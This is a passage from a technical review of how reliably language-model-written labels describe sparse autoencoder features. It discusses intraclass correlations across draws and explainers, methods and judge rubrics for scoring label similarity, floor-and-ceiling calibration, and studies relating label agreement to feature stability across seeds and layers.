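$$\mathrm{ICC}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

The between-feature variance $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ measures how much typical scores differ between features. The within-feature variance $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ measures how much one feature's score varies when only the procedure changes. An ICC of 1 means every feature keeps its score, while an ICC near 0 means a feature's score under one condition barely predicts its score under another. By convention, values below 0.5 are poor and values of at least 0.75 are good.

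Each cell in this table gives the Pythia value first and the Apertus value second. The second column is the average cosine between labels, and the rest are ICCs.

| What varies | Label cosine | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.84 / 0.82 | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw | 0.89 / 0.88 | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
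| Explainer | 0.85 / 0.84 | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Paraphrase | 0.94 / 0.95 | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Similar labels do not guarantee stable scores. A new draw changes the label less than a new explainer does, but it makes the simulation, detection and purity scores far less stable. Paraphrasing a label leaves its simulation and detection scores largely unchanged, so these two scores depend mainly on the label's meaning rather than its wording. The fuzzing score repeats poorly in every row, including the one for paraphrases.

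The low values for corpus are partly legitimate, because a feature may be easier to describe on one kind of text than on another. Van der Ben and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the low values, since scores were also unstable between the Pile and C4, which are both general web text.

The negative ICCs for draws do not imply that repeated draws rank features less consistently than chance, although Van der Ben and colleagues interpret them that way. The version of the ICC they use for draws counts a shift in every feature's score as variation within features. If feature A scores 0.2 on one draw and 0.6 on the next, while feature B scores 0.3 and 0.7, B ranks higher both times. But each feature's two scores differ by 0.4 and the features differ by only 0.1 on each draw, so the estimated ICC is −0.78.

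Something like this happened in the experiment, where the average simulation score on Pythia was 0.52 on one draw and −0.12 on another. Bad luck in sampling individual features can't explain a difference that large across more than 200 features. The five draws also came in the same order on Apertus, with averages within 0.07 of those on Pythia, although the two models have entirely different features. The procedure itself probably caused the differences between draws. For example, it may have used the same random seed for every feature and so picked the same ranks from each feature's list of 100 passages.

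A rough correction for these shifts, using the published means and standard deviations, raises the simulation ICC to about 0.1 on Pythia and 0.04 on Apertus, which is still poor. The ten features with the best simulation scores on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another no more than expected by chance. The shifts therefore don't fully explain the instability, though the negative sign of the uncorrected ICC means less than it seems to.

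Detection may have a low ICC across draws simply because features barely differ in their detection scores. The average score stayed between 0.61 and 0.63 on Pythia, and the standard deviation across features was only about 0.05, so small fluctuations are enough to scramble the features' order.

This matters for comparing SAEs as well as for ranking features. Van der Ben and colleagues estimated that the design of the SAE accounted for 15% of the variance in detection scores on Apertus, and at most 3% in every other case. They call this breakdown approximate because they did not test every combination of conditions. They also used only one scorer and one layer of each model. Still, a small difference between two SAEs' average label scores may come more from the labelling and scoring procedure than from the SAEs. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the evaluation over several draws,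 and treating the results with caution if the ICC is below 0.5 or if the overlap between the top-scoring features is less than twice what chance would give.

### Two features labelled five times

The instability is easiest to see in the two Pythia features with label cosines of 0.883 and 0.964.

| Draw | Feature 13746: subject of the label | Simulation | Feature 2208: subject of the label | Simulation |
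|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | sections of academic papers | −0.32 | algebraic equations and variable assignments | 0.25 |
| 1 | formal or technical documents | 0.40 | the same | 0.73 |
| 2 | technical questions, often from forums | 0.71 | nearly the same | 0.50 |
| 3 | formal or technical documents | 0.45 | the same | −0.01 |
| 4 | technical discussions or academic content | −0.16 | equations with several variables | −0.18 |

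For feature 13746, the wording might explain part of the swing. A label about sections of academic papers makes different predictions from one about forum questions, even though both concern technical writing. (The cosine of 0.883 is close to the Pythia average, so this is what ordinary agreement between repeated labels looks like.)

Van der Ben and colleagues print identical labels for feature 2208 from draws 0, 1 and 3, yet those labels scored 0.25, 0.73 and −0.01, so the wording cannot explain the variation. The detection score was 0.65 on every draw. Van der Ben and colleagues attribute the variation to the passages used for scoring. The two worst draws for feature 2208 were also the two worst for Pythia features on average, which supports this explanation.

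The labels of feature 2208 were almost perfectly repeatable, so a researcher who looked only at them might have assumed that one simulation score was enough. High label similarity therefore cannot replace repeated evaluation. The encoder weights, decoder direction and model were the same on all five draws, so the experiment gives no evidence that the feature itself changed. If a label scored 0.73 on a feature from one training run and −0.01 on its match from another, the gap could easily look like instability between runs, but a single feature can produce the same gap without retraining.

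The result also does not discredit comparing labels, because the labels were the stable part for this feature. Van der Ben and colleagues did not test whether labels also stay similar when the feature is replaced by its match in another run.

### Two labelling methods on 40 features

Labels vary more when the explainer receives a different kind of evidence. *How a failed experiment broke (and fixed) my view on feature labels*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, compares ordinary labels, written from text that activates the feature, with labels written from the output of a natural language autoencoder. This Anthropic tool translates a model's activation vector into a description in words. The new method runs the tool on the activation at the token where the feature fires most strongly, and the explainer condenses several of these descriptions into a label.

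The experiment used 40 randomly chosen features from an SAE for Gemma 3 27B. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote each label from the feature's five strongest examples, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored it on the next ten. The two methods had similar scores only because both did badly, averaging close to chance on detection and fuzzing.

The author then looked for features whose two labels were far apart and examined one of them. The ordinary label was about the word "Redbubble" and function words in instructions for using Redbubble, a print-on-demand platform. The other label was about product listings and selling guides in e-commerce. The three strongest examples mentioned Redbubble. The fourth appeared to come from a honey seller's website, the seventh was a note about a software bug fix, and the eighth was an article about an Indian bandit. The ordinary label described the first three examples well, the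 broader one also covered the fourth, and neither described the seventh or eighth.

The methods also seemed to differ in style. Labels from the natural language autoencoder tended to describe structure, such as truncated phrases, while the ordinary labels named particular words and suffixes. Such a difference lowers the similarity between the two sets of labels regardless of what the features represent.

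The experiment is too small to show how often methods disagree this badly, and the author picked the Redbubble feature because it was an extreme case. The near-chance scores are also hard to interpret. The author suspects that the labelling methods or the tests are at fault, and partly blames writing labels from the top five examples and testing them on lower-ranked ones. Five examples are also few. In Paulo and colleagues' tests, the median detection score rose from 0.71 with ten examples to 0.74 with forty, and then stopped improving. Some of these features may also have no describable theme beyond their first few examples. Any description from the explainer would then be a bad one, and getting a different description in the next training run would not be evidence that the feature had changed.

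## Scoring how similar two labels are

Once both units in a pair have labels, a researcher has to score how similar the labels are. One option is to compare embeddings of the whole labels. Another is BERTScore, which compares the labels token by token. A language model can also rate the pair on a numerical scale or classify it as, for example, "same", "maybe" or "different". A score of 0.8 from one method is not directly comparable to a score of 0.8 from another, and the methods can disagree about which of two pairs is more similar.

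### Cosine between embeddings

In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields*, Kersting, Castelli and colleagues (2026) use SONAR, a text-embedding model that turns each sentence into a vector of 1,024 numbers and can decode such vectors back into text. When they averaged the vectors of a mild sentence and a more intense version of it, the result decoded to a coherent sentence of intermediate intensity, so distances in this space partly reflect differences of degree in meaning. The score for two labels is the cosine between their vectors, as it is for two decoder directions.

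This takes little enough compute to run on every possible pair, and the same two labels always get the same score. The score can range from −1 to 1, but even labels with no concept in common can average above 0.8, as in the previous section.

Negation also barely changes an embedding. "Text that mentions a price" and "text that does not mention a price" share a subject and nearly all their words, so their vectors will usually be close, although no passage fits both descriptions. Opposites such as "opening brackets" and "closing brackets" have the same problem. Negated labels are probably rare, since explainers mostly describe what makes a unit fire, but opposites like the bracket pair are plausible among features for code, dates or quantities.

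### BERTScore

BERTScore, originally a measure for comparing generated text with a reference text, keeps a separate vector for each token. The vectors come from a language model that has processed the whole label, so the same word gets different vectors in different contexts. Each token in one label is compared with every token in the other and keeps its best cosine. For labels with token vectors $\mathbf{a}_1,\dots,\mathbf{a}_p$ and $\mathbf{b}_1,\dots,\mathbf{b}_q$,

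$$P=\frac{1}{p}\sum_{i}\max_j \cos(\mathbf{a}_i,\mathbf{b}_j),\qquad R=\frac{1}{q}\sum_{j}\max_i \cos(\mathbf{a}_i,\mathbf{b}_j),\qquad F=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

$P$ is high if everything in the first label has a close counterpart in the second, and $R$ is high if everything in the second has a close counterpart in the first. When a long label contains a short one, one value can be high and the other low, a difference that a single embedding cosine would not show. The usual output is $F$, which combines the two.

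Token matching gives higher scores to labels that share boilerplate. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) lists labels for features in neighbouring layers, and most begin with stock phrases like "words related to" or "references to". Two of them are "words related to finality or conclusion" and "words related to different types of crusts". Suppose, with invented cosines, that the three shared words match at 1 and every other word has a best match of 0.5. Then $P$ is 4.5/6 = 0.75, $R$ is 5/7 = 0.71 and $F$ is 0.73. Without the stock phrase, every remaining word matches at 0.5, so $F$ is 0.5. The phrase therefore adds 0.23 to the score of two unrelated labels.

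Whole-label embeddings have this problem too, though its size depends on the model. Deleting the openings before scoring would sometimes remove meaning, since a feature for words about law is different from a feature for names of laws. BERTScore can instead give common words less weight, which is gentler. The problem also varies with the explainer. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of more recent labels, such as "exhaustion and fatigue" and "river names and descriptions", that have no opening formula. Raw similarity scores for older labels are therefore not comparable with those for newer ones.

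### Judges and their rubrics

A judge receives two labels and a set of instructions, called the rubric, and returns a number or a word. It doesn't receive the activating text. It should handle negation better than an embedding does, because it can infer that two labels exclude each other, but its verdict depends on how the rubric defines agreement.

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) use GPT-4.1-mini to compare new feature descriptions with existing ones. The model rates each pair from 1 (completely unrelated) to 5 (the same or highly similar), and they rescale the ratings to run from 0 to 1. The prompt instructs the model to choose 5 if it is unsure between 4 and 5, and gives one example per rating. Dogs and cats compared with farm animals is a 2, sunny weather and rain compared with climate conditions is a 3, jazz musicians and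 concerts compared with music is a 4 ("related and fairly similar"), and Shakespeare's plays compared with works by Shakespeare is a 5. The last two pairs get different ratings even though the plays are a subset of the works, just as jazz is a subset of music, so the examples leave unclear how to score a label that is narrower than the other.

Meng and colleagues' rubric defines when two labels agree. They trained a language model to write a label directly from a feature's decoder direction, and a judge compares that label with the existing one. The judge must answer yes if the two are synonymous or strongly overlapping, if one is a subset or superset of the other, or if they have a "strong direct logical/contextual association". It answers no only if they are meaningfully unrelated. In one of their examples, the existing label is "lasting, enduring, eternal states" and the new label is "forever".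 These would count as agreeing under the rubric, although only the first implies that the feature fires on "eternal". The feature's strongest activations were all on the word "forever".

The three-verdict design comes from *Mechanistic Permutability* (Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov, 2024), which used it to check a method for matching features across layers. A score of 3 (SAME) means the labels are about the same things, 2 (MAYBE) that they may or may not be, and 1 (DIFFERENT) that they differ in topic or meaning. In the paper's example of a 3, one label is "words related to data labeling and classification" and the other describes labels or identifiers in a structured format. The topic is arguably the same, but a feature that fires on the word "classification" in an essay may not fire on the ID column of a table. The paper's example of a 2 pairs the first label with one about scientific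 observation and measurement.

The table compares the three rubrics. Entries marked "probably" are readings of the rubric where it has no explicit rule.

| Relation between the labels | Meng and colleagues (yes/no) | Li and colleagues (1 to 5) | Balagansky and colleagues (three verdicts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same meaning, different wording | yes | 5 | same |
| One narrower than the other | yes | 4 or 5 | probably same |
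| Associated, little overlap | yes, if the association is strong | probably 2 or 3 | probably maybe |
| Unrelated | no | 1 | different |

### How the rubric changes the apparent rate of stability

In an invented example of 100 matched pairs, the labels mean the same in 40, one is narrower than the other in 25, they are strongly associated in 20, and they are unrelated in 15. The yes/no rubric gives 85% agreement. The three-verdict rubric gives 65% "same" if the judge treats narrower labels as being about the same things. On the five-point scale, agreement is 40% if narrower labels get 4 and only a 5 counts as a match. The average on that scale, with associated labels rated 3, is 0.69 after rescaling. A paper could report any of these figures as the rate at which labels agree, even though the features and labels are the same in every case.

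Even with a fixed rubric, the agreement rate depends on whether a "maybe" counts as agreement. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* uses the same three-point scheme and reports both the average score and the share of pairs that the judge called similar. If $s$ is that share and $m$ is the share of maybes, the average is $3s+2m+(1-s-m)=1+2s+m$. For the paper's own method on layers 5 and 6 of GPT-2, the average was 2.53 and the similar share was 68%, so about 17% must have been maybes. Counting them as agreement would raise the rate to 85%. Between layers 12 and 25 of Gemma 2 2B, counting maybes would raise the rate from 34% to about 49%. An average alone is even less informative, since a score of 2.0 could come from 100 maybes or from 50 similar pairs and 50 different ones.

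The right rubric depends on the claim being tested. Meng and colleagues ask whether a new label is a reasonable hit for an existing one, and a lenient rubric suits that question. In a test of stability, a lenient rubric misses a common kind of change. Paulo and Belrose note that a feature in a small SAE may be replaced by several more specific features in a larger one. A judge that accepts every subset as a match would count each specific feature as a recurrence of the general one. The cross-modality judge from the first section has the same problem.

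### How reliable are the judges?

A judge can rate the same pair differently on different runs, so the optimal-transport paper repeats each evaluation five times and reports a 90% confidence interval, which is 68.2 ± 1.9 for the GPT-2 figure above. If the five runs rated the same 100 pairs, as the description suggests, the interval reflects variation in the judge's ratings but not in the choice of pairs. A random sample of 100 pairs has a 90% margin of about 8 points for a share near 68%, and only rating more pairs would reduce it.

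Meng and colleagues instead run their judge at temperature 0, which makes the model pick its most likely answer. This removes most of the variation between runs, but a judge that scores a pair wrongly will repeat the error every time.

The order of the two labels can also affect the score. Balagansky and colleagues tell their judge to avoid position bias, but it may still be biased. Li and colleagues' prompt presents one label as predicted and the other as expected. That suits their task, but neither label is the reference in a comparison of two training runs, so a researcher who reuses the prompt for that purpose should score each pair in both orders and average the results.

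Li and colleagues had an annotator check the judge on 100 comparisons. For each one, the annotator saw two predicted labels, each with its expected label, and decided which prediction was better or whether they were equally good. The judge's ratings implied the same answer in 64% of cases, or 81.25% with partial credit for near misses, and the two had opposite preferences in only 3 cases. This is reassuring about the judge's ability to rank pairs, but much less so about the level of its ratings. A judge that rated every pair one point too high would still rank them correctly (apart from ties at the top), but it could inflate a rate of agreement, which depends entirely on how many pairs pass some fixed level. Li and colleagues chose comparisons over absolute ratings because people and judges may start from different baselines.

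They also examined 100 predictions that the judge had given the lowest rating. They attributed about 11% of these ratings to judge error and 43.5% to noisy or wrong reference labels. In one case, the feature fired on phrases like "rather than", the new description was about comparisons and contrasts, and the reference label was about computational processes. The judge correctly rated the two descriptions as different, but it could not detect that the reference was wrong. Because the audit covered only low ratings, it could find missed matches but not false matches, which are the greater danger for a claim of stability.

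### Calibrating against a floor and a ceiling

Much of this becomes easier to interpret if the researcher scores two extra sets of pairs with the same method. The first gives the random-pair floor: keep the two sets of labels, but shuffle the partners, then average the scores. Stock phrases, a compressed scale and a lenient judge all raise this number. The second gives the repeat-label ceiling from the previous section. The calibrated score is then

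$$\text{calibrated}=\frac{\text{observed}-\text{floor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{floor}}.$$

In a made-up example, matched pairs average 0.80, the floor (random labels) is 0.70, and the ceiling (repeated labels) is 0.90. The calibrated score is then (0.80 − 0.70)/(0.90 − 0.70) = 0.50, so matched labels are halfway between the two, although the raw 0.80 looks much better.

This formula is an illustration, not an established standard for feature labels. It is modeled on chance-corrected agreement measures such as Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance and divides by the largest value that difference could take. Kappa sets maximum agreement at 1, but this formula uses the ceiling because even labels for the same unit do not fully agree. BERTScore's optional rescaling also subtracts a baseline, the average score for random sentence pairs, but keeps 1 as the maximum. Using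 1 in the example would give 0.33 and would count variation from the explainer as instability in the features.

Comparing identical text gives the wrong ceiling for the same reason. Li and colleagues give the reference labels a score of 100 out of 100 because each is compared with itself. A second, independently written label would almost certainly score lower, and the formula should use that lower score as the ceiling.

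The same calculation works for a judge's rate of agreement, and it can remove much of the difference between rubrics. For the 100 invented pairs, suppose the lenient judge accepts 20% of random pairs and 95% of repeated labels, while the strict judge accepts 2% and 50%. The lenient rate of 85% becomes 65/75 = 0.87, and the strict rate of 40% becomes 38/48 = 0.79. Real floors and ceilings might not bring the rates this close together, but without them nobody could tell whether rates of 40% and 85% came from different features or just from different judges.

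A calibrated score of 0.50 could mean that half the features have perfect counterparts and the other half are paired with unrelated features, or that all the pairs are moderately similar. The distribution of scores can help distinguish these cases. When the gap between floor and ceiling is small, a small error in any of the three averages can also change the calibrated score considerably. If the true floor in the first example were 0.75, the calibrated score would be 0.33. All three averages should therefore come from the same explainer, prompt and scoring method, with enough pairs to measure each one well.

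Random pairs are also too easy a comparison, since matching selects near neighbours. As a baseline, Li and colleagues gave each test feature the label of the most similar feature in their training set. On a scale from 0 to 100, the similarity of these borrowed labels to the features' own labels averaged 58.5 for Llama 3.1 8B and about 32 for Gemma 2 9B. Some of the neighbours came from other layers and may have been real counterparts, so these averages may be too high for a baseline. Still, a seed comparison that averaged 60 on the Llama scale could be far above random pairs and hardly better than borrowing labels from nearby features. Pairing each feature with its nearest neighbour in its own SAE would provide a second baseline. Calibrating against random pairs won't fix the negation problem either, because randomly chosen labels are seldom opposites.

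### Five pairs from two training runs

Paulo and Belrose give five pairs of labels from two SAEs trained with different seeds. The table lists paraphrases of these labels, each with its detection score in brackets.

| Direction similarity | Label from seed 1 | Label from seed 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations (0.865) | one or a few characters inside a longer word, often in non-English text (0.56) |
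| 0.27 | definite articles and other common words in formal and legal language (0.91) | punctuation or short words that join or separate clauses (0.46) |
| 0.44 | abbreviated places or institutions, usually in legal citations (0.85) | punctuation marks (0.49) |
| 0.75 | percent symbols on values that represent proportions or rates (0.95) | a percentage symbol for a proportion, usually after a number (0.97) |
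| 0.97 | adverbs of frequency, such as "often" and "sometimes" (0.94) | adverbs of frequency, such as "often" and "frequently" (0.99) |

Paulo and Belrose chose these pairs as illustrations, so they are not typical. For the two pairs above 0.7, they picked examples in which both labels had high detection scores. For the other three, they looked for a high score on the first seed and a low one on the second, to show that a feature without a counterpart can still have a good label. The sudden drop in label similarity between 0.75 and 0.44 is partly due to this selection. The verdicts that follow are predictions from the rubrics, not measured scores.

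All the methods should score the adverb pair near the top, and the explainer's different examples of adverbs look like chance variation. The percent pair should score almost as high. Its direction similarity is only just above the 0.7 cutoff, but nothing in the labels suggests that its features are less alike than the adverb features. A judge would probably give both pairs the maximum score, so label similarity would not rank one above the other.

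For the pair scoring 0.44, a judge comparing legal abbreviations with punctuation would probably answer "different". The labels do differ, but abbreviations in legal citations are full of full stops, so the two features could fire on the same stretch of text, perhaps even the same tokens. The second label doesn't help settle this, because its detection score of 0.49 is no better than guessing, which makes it almost useless as a description of its feature.

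The pair at 0.27 is the most awkward, because the methods may rate the labels as similar even though the direction similarity suggests that the features are largely unrelated. Both labels describe small grammatical words in the same wordy style, so an embedding cosine might be fairly high and BERTScore would find many partial matches. The lenient yes/no judge could accept the pair as strongly associated, a three-verdict judge might well choose "maybe", and the pair could get a 2 or 3 on the five-point scale. The labels at 0.10 describe country names in court citations and fragments of foreign words. These are only loosely connected, through abbreviation and language, so most methods should score them low.

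In all three low pairs, the second label has a detection score between 0.46 and 0.56. The average for these SAEs was 0.72, and only a quarter of labels scored below 0.62. Here, dropping every pair in which either label fails some detection threshold would remove exactly the pairs on which the methods might disagree. It would also make the SAE look more stable than it is, because the dropped pairs are the ones without a real counterpart and the remaining labels would agree perfectly. Researchers who drop pairs have to report how many they dropped next to the similarity score.

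## What label agreement has been found to track

If similar labels are a sign of stable features, pairs of features with closer directions should get more similar labels. Song and colleagues checked this with two TopK SAEs for Pythia-160M, trained with different seeds. They paired the features one to one by decoder direction and sorted the pairs into five bins by cosine similarity. GPT-4.1 then labelled the features and rated the similarity of each pair's labels from 1 to 10.

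| Direction similarity | Pairs in the bin | Share of all pairs | Average label similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.065–0.113 | 34 | 0.2% | 1.71 |
| 0.113–0.195 | 311 | 1.9% | 2.19 |
| 0.195–0.336 | 975 | 6.0% | 3.27 |
| 0.336–0.580 | 1,423 | 8.7% | 4.12 |
| 0.580–1.000 | 13,640 | 83.3% | 8.28 |

The labels must therefore carry some information about geometry, probably because they depend on which passages activate each feature. For each feature, GPT-4.1 received the ten passages that activated it most strongly, out of 100,000 texts, and two features with nearly the same direction may share some of these passages.

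### How much the five averages can support

GPT-4.1 rated only 20 pairs per bin, or 100 of the 16,383. If the ratings in a bin have a standard deviation of 2 points, each average has a 95% margin of error of about 0.9 points. The steps from 1.71 to 2.19 and from 3.27 to 4.12 could then be chance, but the jump to 8.28 could not. The data are therefore much better evidence of a gap between the top bin and the rest than of a steady rise.

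The top bin is also very wide, covering everything from 0.58 to 1, because the bins are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. It mixes pairs that fail the usual 0.7 cutoff with pairs whose directions are almost identical. Most must be of the second kind, because these SAEs could only average 0.82 overall if the top bin averaged about 0.9. The 8.28 therefore mostly describes near-duplicates and gives little information about pairs at 0.6 or 0.7, where researchers would most want help.

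Averages also hide how much the ratings vary within a bin. Song and colleagues print five example pairs from each bin, and a rating of 6 occurs in the second, third and fourth bins. A pair with that rating could have a cosine anywhere from 0.11 to 0.58. Here are four of the examples, with the labels paraphrased:

| Direction similarity | Label from the first SAE | Label from the second SAE | Rating |
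|---|---|---|---|
| 0.113–0.195 | repeated or paired symbols that separate sections in code | closing angle brackets that end mathematical expressions | 6 |
| 0.336–0.580 | the colour yellow, when describing objects | the word "yellow", alone or in colour phrases | 9 |
| 0.336–0.580 | diseases, particularly cancer | scientific terms for important issues or processes | 5 |
| 0.580–1.000 | function definitions, between the parameters and the body | opening curly braces that begin a function body | 9 |

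The "yellow" features look stable when compared by label, but not when compared by direction. They may fire on different uses of the word, a difference that the labels don't capture, or the 0.7 cutoff may be too strict for this pair. Telling which explanation is right would require comparing where the two features fire. The last pair is the opposite case, since its labels are worded rather differently but describe the same spot in a piece of code.

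In every bin, the five pairs printed as examples have a higher average rating than the 20 sampled pairs. All five from the top bin got 9 or 10, but the sample average for that bin is 8.28, so some sampled pairs must have scored lower. The printed examples therefore never show features with close directions getting different labels.

Some of the labels may also describe the prompt instead of the text. The prompt marked activating tokens with double angle brackets, and five of the 50 printed labels mention angle brackets or a ">" sign, all of them in the four lower bins. Song and colleagues don't discuss this, and some of these features may fire on brackets in the text. But if the explainer was describing the prompt's marks, it could give similar labels to unrelated features. This may have happened with the first pair in the table.

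There is no average score for repeat labels of the same feature to serve as a ceiling for the top bin's 8.28. The lowest bin's 1.71 can serve as a rough floor, since the cosines in that bin are not far above what unrelated directions would give. With that floor, the top bin is 90% of the way to the ceiling if two labels for the same feature would average 9, and 79% if they would average 10.

A researcher who compares labels also needs the inference in the other direction, from labels to geometry, and this depends on how many pairs have close directions to begin with. In this SAE, 83% of matched pairs are in the top bin before anyone reads a label. Suppose that 75% of the pairs in the top bin get a rating of at least 8, and 10% of the others do. Then 97% of the pairs with such a rating have close directions. In an SAE where only 30% of pairs are in the top bin, the same labels and the same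 judge would give 76%. (The 75% and 10% are invented, because Song and colleagues report only averages.)

Few rare features contributed to the result. Only 16% of matched pairs fire fewer than about 54 times per million tokens, and since these pairs have lower cosines on average, they probably account for no more than three of the 20 pairs in the top bin. Song and colleagues do not break label similarity down by frequency, but they warn that rare features, such as those for low-resource languages, may be less consistent and that researchers could overlook them for that reason.

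They therefore found a correlation with geometry that holds on average and mainly for features that fire fairly often. They say their plots also show a correlation between direction similarity and activation overlap, but the plots only compare how often the two features fire. Two features can each fire on one token in a thousand without ever firing on the same token.

Song and colleagues changed their description of the result between versions of the paper, though the numbers stayed the same. In the 2025 preprint, they called the rating of the labels a "functional similarity score" and concluded that high vector similarity "reliably indicates" features that are functionally equivalent. GPT-4.1 was given only two descriptions of activating text, so the experiment could not support a claim about function. The 2026 version correctly calls the rating explanation similarity and describes it as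 "a partial proxy for downstream functional usefulness", for example in steering.

### Labels that predict stability

Gerasimov and colleagues asked instead whether stable features have a different kind of label from unstable ones. Their 96 SAEs for GPT-2 allow a much finer measure of stability than two runs do. A feature with a match in 38 of the other 95 SAEs, for example, has an estimated reappearance probability of 38/95 = 0.40. They call a feature stable if this probability is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. About 52% of features were stable and 10% unstable.

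The language model Qwen3-32B wrote the labels, and Gerasimov and colleagues kept those with a detection score above 0.7. They then counted how often certain words appeared.

| Word in the label | Unstable features (1,020 labels) | Probability 0.05 to 0.10 (220 labels) | Stable features (6,547 labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| substring | 38.9% | 20.9% | 11.3% |
| starting | 27.6% | 8.2% | 5.2% |
| letter | 10.8% | 6.8% | 3.7% |
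| phrase | 4.1% | 20.5% | 32.0% |
| construction | 0.8% | 3.2% | 6.0% |

Labels of unstable features tend to be about spelling, such as the letters "Tor" at the start of a word, while labels of stable features are more often about what words do in a sentence, such as "so as to" and other phrases that express a purpose. The middle column suggests that spelling labels are most typical of features that almost never recur, since features that recur in just 5% to 10% of runs already have noticeably different labels.

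To test how much a label reveals about a feature's stability, Gerasimov and colleagues gave GPT-5 100 labels, half from stable features and half from unstable ones, marked only as 0 or 1. GPT-5 then sorted 100 new labels without being told what the numbers meant, and got 88% right. With 100 test labels, the margin of error is about 6 points. The test also left out features of intermediate stability, which are presumably harder to classify.

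Half the features in the test set were unstable, but stable features are far more common in practice. In the table, 87% of the labels from the two extreme groups belong to stable features. If GPT-5 were 88% accurate on both groups, only about 53% of the features it called unstable would actually be unstable. Labels of unstable features are also over three times as likely to contain the word "substring", but the word appears in about 740 labels of stable features and 400 of unstable ones, so discarding every feature with that word in its label would remove mostly stable features.

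A label's detection score is a much poorer guide to stability. Stable features score higher on average in GPT-2. But when Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, features could still get high scores even though hardly any recurred across seeds.

None of this is evidence about whether labels agree, because GPT-5 saw one label per feature and never the label of its match in another run. It could predict that a feature for "so as to" will recur just from knowing that features for constructions usually do. Label agreement can also conflict with a prediction based on the kind of label. If two runs both produce a feature for words starting with "Tor", the labels agree perfectly, even though that kind of label suggests an unstable feature.

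In Bayesian terms, the kind of label a feature has changes the prior odds that it has a real counterpart, and agreement between the labels of a matched pair changes those odds again. Spelling labels may be weak evidence in both respects if a judge treats two labels about different word beginnings as related.

### Unstable features in a stable region

A feature that does not recur may still reflect something that other runs also capture. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the main directions of the space spanned by one run's unstable SAE features accounted for another run's unstable features almost as well as the second run's own main directions did. A simple classifier trained on one SAE to identify unstable features from their decoder directions worked about equally well on another.

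They explain this with a synthetic example. Each activation has 32 dimensions and is the sum of 8 features drawn from a set of 100. Of these 100 features, 80 point in general directions and 20 lie in a single plane. SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the first 80 almost perfectly every time, but a feature in the plane reappeared with a probability of only about 0.25. The plane itself recurs across seeds, but with so many features in two dimensions, different sets of directions can describe it about equally well, and the seed determines which set an SAE learns.

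GPT-2's unstable features effectively use 450 to 500 of its 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for an equal number of stable features. Even a random 450-dimensional subspace would capture, on average, 59% of a direction's squared length, so some overlap between runs is inevitable. Gerasimov and colleagues say their results do not prove that every unstable feature arises this way.

If this explanation is right for many features, comparing labels pair by pair will understate how much two runs have in common. Suppose one SAE has a feature for words starting with "Tor", and its nearest match in another SAE is for words starting with "Tro". A strict judge would call the labels different and a lenient one might call them related, but neither could tell from this pair that both SAEs had divided up the same region of word beginnings. Comparing each run's labels as a group might show this, because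 both runs would have many labels about word beginnings even if few individual labels agreed.

Missing an unstable feature may not matter much for some purposes. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of features from the SAE's reconstruction and measured how well the model still predicted the next token. Removing stable features did considerably more damage than removing four times as many unstable ones. Stable features fire about 2.4 times as often, but removing four times as many unstable features more than makes up for that difference.

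### Labels across layers

Matching features across layers is harder to assess because the features themselves may change from one layer to the next. In the best-known early attempt, Balagansky and colleagues (2024) matched features in Gemma 2 by finding the pairing with the smallest squared difference between SAE weights. They followed 100 features through 16 layers and had a language model judge about 1,600 pairs of existing GPT-4o labels, using the three verdicts described in the previous section.

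Almost no pairs in the early layers got the verdict "same", and the share began to rise only after layer 10. In the later layers, pairs with a smaller weight difference were more likely to get "same", which agrees with what Song and colleagues later found across seeds.

The near-zero rate in early layers could mean that the features change, that the matching fails or that the labels are poor. Balagansky and colleagues also measured how likely matched features were to fire together. This was lower in the early layers too, but not zero, so some pairs had related behaviour that their labels did not reflect. They suggest that early features may respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to describe. They also note that the early SAEs differ widely in how many features are active at once, and acknowledge that their method fails to align similar features in those layers.

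Seed instability is probably not the main cause of the mismatched labels. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on layer 7 of Gemma 2 2B, which is in the range where labels almost never matched, and found that 65% of features were stable across seeds and only 4% were unstable. The comparison is rough because they used TopK SAEs and Balagansky and colleagues used a different type.

A more serious objection, which concerns the later layers, is that the Gemma Scope SAEs shared a seed, which may have made their features easier to match. If so, SAEs with independent seeds would get "same" verdicts less often. The shared seed had not kept the features in the same order, since the weights differed much more when Balagansky and colleagues paired features by number (feature 1 with feature 1, and so on) than when they used their matching. It might still have made matching easier in less obvious ways.

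Readers can use the lists of labels in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* to see whether a theme carries over between neighbouring layers, but the lists do not give a rate of agreement.

More recently, *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* argues against matching features by decoder direction, since SAEs at distant layers learn to reconstruct very different activations. Its method represents a feature by the places in a text where it fires most strongly, weighted by how strongly it fires at each. To compare features from two layers, the method takes the model's activations at all these places from one of the layers. The distance between the features is the least movement needed to shift the weight from one set of places to the other, based on those activations.

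For example, suppose two features fire at the same two places, one with weights 0.75 and 0.25 and the other with 0.5 and 0.5. A quarter of the weight has to move, so the distance is 0.25 times the distance between the model's activations at the two places. Features that never fire on the same token can also be close if the model represents the tokens they fire on similarly.

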